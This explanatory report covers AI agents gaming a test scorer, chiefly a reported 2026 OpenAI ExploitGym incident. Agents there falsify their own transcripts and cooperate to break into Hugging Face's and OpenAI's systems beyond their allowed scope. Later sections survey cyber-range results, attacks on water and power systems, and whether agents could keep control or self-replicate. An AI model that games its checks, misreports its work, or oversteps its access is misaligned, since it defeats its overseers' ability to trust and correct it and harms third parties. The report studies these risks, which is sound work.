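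The trouble had begun in training on 8 May, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that couldn't reach some files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried to break into an internal service that supplied software to agents. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

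The next evening, an agent with an impossible task found another way to leave messages and asked for help. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. However, some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. As far as METR could tell, the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

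Hundreds of agents worked together to cheat on a check that didn't exist. One of them coordinated the work and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents built easier versions of the software they were supposed to attack, some tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and others studied the scorer. METR found falsified records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though all of these appeared to be small trials.

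This project led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents sought records of earlier tests, stored on the site, that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and the next day agents used previously unknown flaws to enter the company's production systems. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for several hours quickly joined the attack, and about 700 agents took part in all. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

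Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR never learned why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on the 13th and disclosed the break-in on the 16th. Meanwhile, agents were breaking further into OpenAI's own research network, where they gained administrator access to a cluster of computers. OpenAI noticed on 19 July and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

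### What were the agents after?

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. It judged that the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its code for about 60 agents, and to find solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't check these labels in detail, and other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack.

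OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions, and Fortune (2026) likewise reports that they were looking for answers. But OpenAI also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face even after having the correct flag for days, which supports METR's interpretation that they were trying to make the scorer accept it.

Little of this behavior came from agents misreading their permissions. The instructions limited each agent to the specified weakness, and agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One agent acknowledged this but carried on, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

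Wanting to finish the task isn't a good explanation either, because the task was to exploit a particular weakness, and a faked record of doing so is useful only for getting a score. This is the clearest sign in the incident that agents were pursuing what they thought the scorer would reward. OpenAI calls this metagaming, which is when a model reasons about how it is trained or tested in order to maximise reward. The agents also treated the scorer as a program running on a computer that they might be able to alter, so they had clearly grasped something like Cohen's camera hypothesis.

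However, many agents damaged their own chances in order to help others. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably destroy the software they needed for their own task. A reward maximiser might do this if it had nothing to lose, and some of the volunteers believed exactly that. They had seen the flag too early and expected the scorer to disqualify them. But other agents set up programs to report on the scorer after they had submitted their work and stopped running. The programs could malfunction and make an agent fail, and they offered it no benefit. Agents described this as altruistic, which is difficult to square with an agent that cares only about its own reward. (One agent did weigh the risks to its own task and deleted its program just before submitting.)

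OpenAI believes the cooperation came from training in which agents worked together with an official messaging tool. Training had also rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another was told to give a social-media post a particular time but had no button for this, so it took over the computer and changed the time that way. Both kinds of behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, as Turner's account predicts.

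### Safeguards and other incidents

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how capable the models were. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work, and without the instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also was not monitoring their chains of thought. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

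Classifiers only block actions, so a missing classifier can't give an agent a motive, but missing instructions might, because the agent reads its instructions before deciding what to do. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and scaffolding could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The figure is OpenAI's own, and the company has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. If the figure is right, the tendency depends heavily on context, but even a hundredfold reduction might leave some failures among tens of thousands of agents.

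On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, which Anadolu Agency describes as misconfigured. A model in a misconfigured test could easily mistake a real company for part of the exercise, so a misunderstanding about permission is more plausible here than in OpenAI's case. But The Decoder, citing METR, reports that Anthropic has also described agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, which looks much more like the OpenAI case.

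AISI also had an incident, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). We can't tell from this count whether the agents were pursuing a score, trying to finish the task or misunderstanding the limits.

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated attacks on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers were off. Astra had instructions not to do this, so a misunderstanding is unlikely, but an agent determined to finish its task could behave the same way as one that wanted reward. The figures also don't show that Astra was more than four times as willing to break the rules, because they count only completed attacks and leave out any that Sol tried and failed to carry out.

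### Do the models want reward?

The most direct test changes only what a model believes about its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, does this by using synthetic documents, as Jose and Stastny did, to instil contrasting beliefs in models. Suppose one copy of a model comes to believe that its grader prefers short reports, and another that it prefers long ones. If a user asks both for a full account and the first copy writes three lines, it is putting what it believes the grader prefers over what the user asked for.

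Apollo Research concludes from the study that RL can increase reward-seeking during training, and that the resulting models may act against their developers' intentions when they believe this will bring more reward. This is a problem for Turner's view, because a model whose behaviour depends on its beliefs about reward is doing more than repeating old habits. The study doesn't show that reward is the model's final goal. A model might please its grader because it values approval, or because it wants something else and expects approval to help. In October 2026 Apollo also reported that GLM-5.3, another language model, sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour. A model would need to do this to behave well now for the sake of a later aim.

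Today's models sometimes chase a score against their instructions, and they will tamper with records and break into other companies' computers to get it. That makes the first half of Cohen's argument, that pursuing reward leads to tampering, considerably more plausible than it was when he put it to the MPs. The second half, that tampering leads to a takeover, has much less support. The main threat to the agent Cohen describes would be the people who could switch it off. The agents in the Hugging Face attack put great effort into deceiving an automated scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from humans. When Hugging Face locked them out, the agents METR quotes waited, or told the others that their access had stopped working.

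The best candidates for power-seeking are the agents that gathered credentials and access because these might be useful to the group, but the group wanted the credentials and access mainly to cheat on a test. The break-in at OpenAI between 13 and 19 July, when agents became administrators of a research cluster, might reveal more about why they wanted such access. It fell outside METR's investigation, so the only published account comes from OpenAI.

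## How well do models do in tests of breaking into networks and industrial controls?

The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a real company's systems, but one incident can't show how often they would succeed or what would stop them. To find out, testers set up cyber ranges, where they can repeat the same attack many times and change one thing at a time.

### How a range works

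The simplest test of hacking skill is a task like those in ExploitGym, with one piece of software, one weakness and one hidden flag. AISI has about a hundred such tasks at four levels of difficulty. The hardest, the expert tasks, are for people with more than ten years' experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

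A real attack needs many of these skills in the right order, on different computers. AISI's experts therefore build ranges, which are small company networks made of virtual computers, with deliberate weaknesses that lead, one after another, to a final target. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four network sections. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, which AISI assumes an attacker has already obtained. The agent's score is the number of steps it completes.

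Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the budget covers everything the model reads as well as everything it writes. An agent rereads its transcript before each command, so if the transcript is 100,000 tokens long, the budget allows only about 1,000 commands.

The Last Ones has no defenders, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. It could make a mistake that would alert a real company within minutes and still continue its attack.

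### Twenty computers and no defenders

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

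Each version of Mythos Preview made only ten attempts, so the difference between them could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, the newer version would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time by chance. Even a real doubling of the success rate would not require a large improvement in skill. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that got each one right 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and a model that got each one right 98.4% of the time would finish 60%.

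The Last Ones tests entering a network, the second stage on the scale from a plan to lasting control. It covers only the later part of that stage, because the agent starts inside the network.

AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system and includes the third stage, operating equipment. Mythos Preview couldn't finish it in April, but it got stuck among the ordinary computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed 3 of 10 attempts, the first completions by any model. This was a clear advance, though the newer version could have been better at operating the equipment or only better at reaching it.

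Both ranges are tiny compared with a large company's network. *RangeFactory* (2026) used automatically generated ranges to test agents on the same 287 attack chains in networks of different sizes. In the larger networks, agents spent much more effort exploring irrelevant computers, but their success rate fell only moderately. Even the best model failed on nearly half of the 1,148 ranges when it had a map of the network, the necessary passwords and a list of the known flaws. However, each model had only one attempt at each version of a range, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns. AISI's agents can work for much longer, so the time limit may have caused some of these failures.

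### A network with no planted way in

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security design. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't plant a route to the target. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

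In December 2026, two models gained administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part of a simulated network, starting with a connection but no password. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth early. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

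| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |

A perfect record over 12 runs doesn't prove that a model will always succeed, since one with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty. But luck can't plausibly explain the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra models also worked in a way that AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. According to Help Net Security, which quotes AISI's technical report, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

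The most important of AISI's several reasons for caution is that no security team was defending the network. Automatic protection ran on the computers, but nobody was there to read its warnings or shut anything down. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median run took most of a day. A competent team might well notice an intruder in that time, especially if the intruder was experimenting on the defences. An organisation that leaves warnings unread over the weekend would be in much the same position as AISI's simulated company.

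A misconfigured router gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to reach by first breaking into the outer ones. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The result therefore applies to the second stage of control and, like The Last Ones, leaves out the initial break-in. The next version of Zero Energy will test models from one starting position outside the network and one inside it.

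An attacker could plausibly start inside a network by taking advantage of someone else's break-in. In the tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by using another model's progress against the same target.

The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, which would matter a great deal for an organisation that installs updates within hours but much less for one that takes months. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections as well, because they didn't work well in the simulation.

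Zero Energy differs from real companies in some ways that could make it either easier or harder to break into. It is small and has no cloud services, real employees or forgotten old machines. Cloud services might have blocked the models' route, while an old machine or a careless employee might have offered an easier one. The goal was also narrow, and reaching it didn't involve any industrial equipment.

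AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test shows what the models can do rather than what customers can get them to do. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. AISI's test ran without internet access, and AISI separately monitored what the models did. These were sensible precautions, since agents in earlier tests had attacked targets outside the exercise.

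Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. But he wrote that the result shouldn't be taken as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His view seems to fit the evidence, as long as "some share" means the companies whose networks nobody is monitoring.

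*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, provides another comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The challenges used real software and hardware and involved finding previously unknown flaws. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any in the hardest group, Elite. Oddly, both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Perhaps each group had few challenges, or the people who rated the difficulty found different things hard than the models did. In either case, Astra's lead over Sol is more informative than its score at any one level. Irregular found a similar improvement on a set of complete attack scenarios, from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra.

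### Real controllers and a robotic arm

In October 2026 the US technology and consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton reported a test on real industrial equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia has a mock factory with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including working controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that AI models met all eight of the company's objectives. For the last, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

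The models received the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents, code or guidance on industrial equipment. They still worked out what many of the devices were for. One model recognised that a relay, which cuts the power when it detects an electrical fault, was critical for safety. Another found that a single computer had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified, so controlling that computer would have given it access to all 14. This weakens the argument that models trained mainly on text know too little about physical equipment to operate it, at least when the equipment is common and the task is to stop or move it.

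Human operators had to approve any physical action and may have caught some mistakes, so the test doesn't show that a model would have completed the operation on its own. Meeting all eight objectives also isn't a success rate, since it doesn't show how many attempts each one took.

In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting among the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The models took hours on Zero Energy, and the difference is more likely due to how the two networks were protected than to the models' skill. In Booz Allen's laboratory, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' ordinary functions. A skilled engineer could have done the same, though the work used to take several specialists days. Firewalls and network zones slowed the models down, but the models often found another way through. One controller initially rejected a stop command,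 and in one run a setting on the equipment prevented a model from starting a motor remotely.

Booz Allen's result covers the second and third stages of control, and the third stage used real equipment. The test didn't reach the fourth stage, disruption, because a robotic arm in a laboratory provides no service to anyone. It also didn't include a contest with the owners over who would keep control.

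ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* describes a separate test of 18 American and Chinese models. Booz Allen concluded from it that a leading model can go from initial access to full control of a network without human direction. The company also claims that its countermeasures reduced the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95%. It has a commercial interest in both findings because it sells defences against AI attacks, and its announcement presents a product called Vellox Labs Guile as a way to put its approach into practice. That doesn't make the tests wrong, and AISI's results make the first finding quite believable, but the second needs independent confirmation.

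### Plans for attacking water and power

Booz Allen's test used a factory, while the security company Frenos tested models on attacks against water and power systems, though only on paper and in simulations. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos ran 16,980 tests on ten models: 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan, and 576 simulated runs.

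Three commercial models produced a workable plan in 89.5% to 92.9% of their attempts. The other models did worse, so the headline figure of 90% applies only to these three. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the best foreign one scored 36.2% and the best American one scored 5.2%.

These percentages are less precise than the total of 16,980 suggests. If Frenos divided the planning attempts evenly, each model made about 252. At a success rate of around 90%, the margin of error is then nearly 4 percentage points either way, enough to account for the whole difference between the top three models. That margin is too small to explain the gap of more than 50 points between them and the strongest open-weight model. The gap might reflect skill, but a model that refuses to plan an attack would presumably also score badly. Frenos didn't name the models, so other researchers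 can't easily check which explanation is right.

A plan that a grader accepts may still fail. Frenos gave the models information about the target, and said that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. For example, a plan to shut down a water company's pumps is missing a large part of the work if it assumes the attacker already has the administrator's password. Frenos also said that the study didn't show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. The results therefore apply only to the first stage of control. They add little to the results from AISI's ranges, where a model has to carry out its plan and deal with what goes wrong.

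Frenos, which sells security services, used the study to urge infrastructure operators to separate their networks, restrict remote access and watch more closely for intruders. This advice is sound, and the NCSC gives much the same, but Frenos has a commercial reason to emphasise the three highest scores.

### Newer models or bigger budgets?

Attackers can buy a bigger compute budget today, but they have to wait for a better model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* can be used to compare the two. It estimates models' time horizons on AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks. A time horizon here is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time.

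| | Horizon with 2.5 million tokens | Horizon with 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The frontier in mid-2026 | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

For a given model, 20 times as many tokens made the horizon six or seven times as long. With a given budget, the frontier's horizon was three to three and a half times as long as that of the other model. The gains multiply, and the better model gained slightly more from the extra tokens. (The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task takes a person 12 hours.)

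AISI says that until recently a larger token budget rarely changed the results, because models lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from mistakes. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, apparently because it couldn't do the next steps. No model finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. The first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million, but McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version had nearly levelled off by then. Its score was high but still short of the full 32 steps, so more tokens alone probably wouldn't have made it finish every time.

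McFadyen and colleagues also compared successive models on 71 of the shorter tasks. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. Newer models had more tasks within reach, solved them more reliably and used fewer tokens on the ones they solved. The gains in reach and reliability were largest on the hardest tasks. The fall in cost between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy fits this pattern. AISI says a bigger budget, better scaffolding or some human guidance might have improved the results on Zero Energy, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence about its limits than the Astra models' successes are about their abilities.

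Gains from giving a model more tokens come from scaling alone, but a newer model's gains are harder to explain. Its developers may have used more computing power, a larger network, better training tasks or a new method, and its score on a range doesn't show which. The tests do show that more computation during use makes a large difference once a model is good enough to use it, and that this computation is fairly cheap. AISI estimates that work that takes a human an hour requires millions of tokens, and a week's work requires billions. At roughly the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, a billion tokens would cost about $2,300, which a small criminal group could afford.

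AISI has repeatedly underestimated the overall trend. In November 2025 it estimated that the cybersecurity horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded that trend. These figures all assume a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million.

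However, these tests become less informative as models improve. AISI has only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the small budget. Tasks that a model always completes establish a minimum for its ability but not how far it exceeds that minimum. Ranges have the same problem once a model solves every run, which is why both AISI and RAND want tests with active defenders.

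CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian account of AISI's announcement, reports that AISI raised its forecasts throughout 2026 but progress still outpaced them. Before April, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, solved the much harder Zero Energy.

The strongest models are available only through their developers, who can refuse requests and ban users. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, however, can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On the shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model released four months earlier, and on The Last Ones, about as well as one released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had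 been six to ten months. A full-budget attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude models it matched.

An open model that trailed GPT-6 Astra by four to seven months would appear between January and April 2027, and Haigh expects open models of comparable ability in 2027. But AISI measured the gap before any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and it says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those models' jumps in ability.

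## What separates a break-in from lasting control of a power grid or water system?

In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model moved a robotic arm and nobody tried to retake control of it. An intruder at a working water company or power station has to get past equipment that engineers installed partly to limit the harm from accidents, and then overcome the owners' efforts to undo what the intruder has done.

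### What stands between an intruder and the pumps

Suppose an intruder takes over the office computers of the company that owns the hilltop reservoir. A careful company keeps its operational technology (OT) on a separate network with one or two guarded connections to the offices, so the intruder can read customers' bills but can't start a pump. Some companies also install a device that lets data out of the OT network but not in.

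The intruder then has to learn how the site works. A pump controller identifies a valve only by a numbered address in memory, and the company's drawings may be the only record of whether that valve fills the reservoir or drains it. According to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃*, Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told reporters in Japan in November 2026 that infrastructure used to differ greatly between countries and industries. A substation in Washington had different equipment from one in Tokyo, so until about 2021 attackers had to build each physically destructive attack separately, he said. This protection seems to be weakening. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that operators in different industries tend to rely on the same technology, and that Lee knew of victims outside the water sector in a July 2026 wave of attacks on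 American water systems.

Some safety equipment works whatever the controller commands. For example, pressure in a pipe can force a relief valve open. But a safety function that runs on the same controller as the pump can fail when that controller does. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* describes a warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about attackers who falsified operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, which created unsafe conditions without the operators' knowledge.

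If other safeguards fail, staff can disconnect the computers, work the valves by hand and reload the controllers from a backup. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice issued during the July attacks, advises utilities to practise manual operation and to check a backup for the attacker's changes before loading it.

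### Small utilities

According to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a summary of official records, the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and without an IT department. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were breaking basic federal cybersecurity rules. Some had never changed a default password, and others used one login for the whole staff.

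Chris Hughes, one of two water and wastewater operators in the small town of Cavendish, Vermont, told McLaughlin he found it scary to be the only door between Iranian hackers and the town's water. Even a utility that knows about a flaw may be unable to fix it quickly. The manufacturer has to certify the repair, the plant may have to stop while someone installs it, and for some old devices no repair exists.

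Networks that operators believe are separate may also be connected. CISA warned in July that attackers were reaching controllers through undocumented cellular modems that vendors or contractors had installed. The FBI and EPA suggested putting such modems on a private access point name (APN), a closed section of a mobile phone network. The following month, CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency team, disclosed an attack on a heat and power plant that had involved a private APN. The team said nobody had observed that route before.

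How well a utility can run by hand depends partly on how many operators it has. Suppose a town has 16 pumping stations and sewage tanks, and an operator needs 45 minutes to drive to each one and adjust it. One operator would need 12 hours to cover them all, and four would need three. If a sewage tank overflows after four hours without pumping, four operators could reach every site in time, but one could not. However, a small plant, unlike a national grid, is often simple enough for one person to run by hand.

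### How long have real attacks lasted?

Russia began attacking Ukraine's power grids in 2015. On 23 December that year, intruders who had spent months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies used the companies' own controls to open circuit breakers. They also damaged some of the equipment that let engineers operate the substations remotely. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. A year later, malicious software carried out many of the same steps at a single large substation near Kyiv.

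On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, cyberattacks hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant in Poland. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) concludes that the aim was purely destructive and compares the attacks to arson. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers disrupted communications but did not interrupt the supply of electricity or heat.

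SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed U.S. water and wastewater systems that attackers had targeted in July 2026. In Braham, Minnesota, a well pump stopped. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. The town's water tower usually holds enough for two days, so emptying it would have taken an outage about 32 times as long. An attack also shut down a small gas generator in Britain that month, according to ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant ‘should concern every organization’*.

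| Attack | Scale | How long | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Three regional electricity companies | One to six hours | About 225,000 customers without power |
| Ukraine, 2016 | One large substation | Just over an hour | Loss of about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity |
| Poland, 2025 | More than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant heating almost half a million customers | No interruption of supply | None to electricity or heat |
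| Braham, 2026 | A town of about 1,700 people | About 90 minutes | A request to use less water |
| Britain, 2026 | One small gas generator | Four days | None noticeable |

The longest of these shutdowns, four days at a British generator, did the least harm. The effect on the public depends on whether other generators can make up the loss, and here they easily could. A government source quoted in Business Today's *Landmark hit* called the generator "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". One security consultant said in Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) that four days might even be a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack.

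Other American towns fared worse than Braham. The FBI received reports of flooding and lost water pressure, and some utilities told residents to boil their water because untreated groundwater can seep into pipes when pressure falls. A Minnesota police memo cited in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states* (Lyngaas, 2026) described such contamination as a likely aim of the attack, although no utility had reported any. Many other utilities lost only the ability to monitor their systems. Alpena Township in Michigan kept supplying water and removing sewage while its remote monitoring was down, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack*.

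The attackers had changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which locked the operators out. Locking an owner out of a controller isn't the same as running the plant, though, and the operators bypassed the controllers. In Plymouth, Minnesota, they disconnected the devices at two water towers and 14 sewage stations and worked by hand.

These cases are a poor guide to the worst an attacker could do, because none of the attackers seems to have tried to keep control. A group that wants to frighten Americans during a war may have achieved its aim once the attack makes the news. Physical damage would also take much longer to repair. The Ukrainian engineers only had to close breakers that still worked, whereas a new large transformer can take more than a year to arrive. Finding out what happened takes longer than restoring service, and CERT Polska spent more than three months investigating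 the second Polish plant.

Some intruders have stayed in infrastructure networks for years, but only by avoiding notice. American agencies reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese state, had been inside US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently preparing to disrupt them in a future crisis. Using this access would expose it, and the group would then have to hold control against engineers trying to take it back.

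Help Net Security reports that nobody has publicly attributed the attacks on American water systems or the British generator to AI. Those who attacked the water systems hardly needed AI, since many of the controllers were on the open internet with default passwords.

### Claude and the water utility in Monterrey

In one case, investigators know that AI did much of the work. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Gambit Security, which recovered the attacker's files, asked Dragos to study the intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

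The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude planned the work, wrote the tools and revised them when something failed, while the GPT models sorted the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish. The main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for jobs such as stealing passwords and moving between computers. In two days, Claude turned a basic system for controlling the hijacked computers into one of professional quality.

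Within hours of gaining access to the office network, Claude found a server that linked the offices to the industrial equipment. The attacker had shown no previous interest in such equipment and no real knowledge of it. Claude identified the server as a way towards the controls, noticed that its login page required only a password, and read the manufacturer's documentation. It then compiled a list of likely passwords, including defaults and ones specific to the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

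Only a single password protected the utility at this point, and it was lucky that Claude couldn't guess it. Dragos worked from files the attacker left behind, so the lack of evidence doesn't completely rule out a later success. But even with the right password, the attacker would only have reached the third stage of control and would still have had to contend with the staff.

The case is evidence that the models can work quickly and take some initiative, but a person chose the victim and ordered the search, so it isn't evidence of an agent seeking infrastructure for itself. Dragos concludes that the models used familiar techniques and added no new industrial ones. It also says it has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure autonomously in any real attack. Dragos sells industrial security, so one might have expected it to say something more alarming.

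### Computing power and money

People trying to keep control of a power grid can physically occupy the control room, but an AI agent has to keep its neural network running on computers that belong to someone else. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, they gained somewhere to run commands, but their neural networks still ran at OpenAI.

To escape this dependence, an agent would need a copy of its own parameters and somewhere to run them. A network with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so just holding it in memory would require 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The computer that runs a water pump couldn't do this, and neither could a hijacked laptop. The agent would have to rent or break into a data centre, where the owner pays for the electricity and might well notice. An agent built on an open-weight model could get the parameters more easily,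 but it would need the same sort of hardware.

Money looks like a smaller obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on AISI's hardened network cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, running one agent at each of 100 utilities, day and night, would cost around $26,000 a day, or just under $10 million a year. A successful criminal gang could pay that, but it would be harder to keep paying while police were asking banks and data centres to close the gang's accounts.

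The agent would also need a way to make physical repairs. Pumps wear out, storms bring down power lines, and Hughes and his colleagues in the water industry have to deal with squirrels that chew through wires. Without a large number of capable robots, the agent would have to get people to do the repairs by deceiving, paying or threatening them. Those people could stop work or do the job badly on purpose.

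### Could copies survive a shutdown?

Switching off one computer does little to stop an agent that can copy itself faster than people can find the copies. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in AI development, told Parliament that success rates in AISI's tests of self-replication had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. It described self-replication as the ability to spread and persist without human authorisation.

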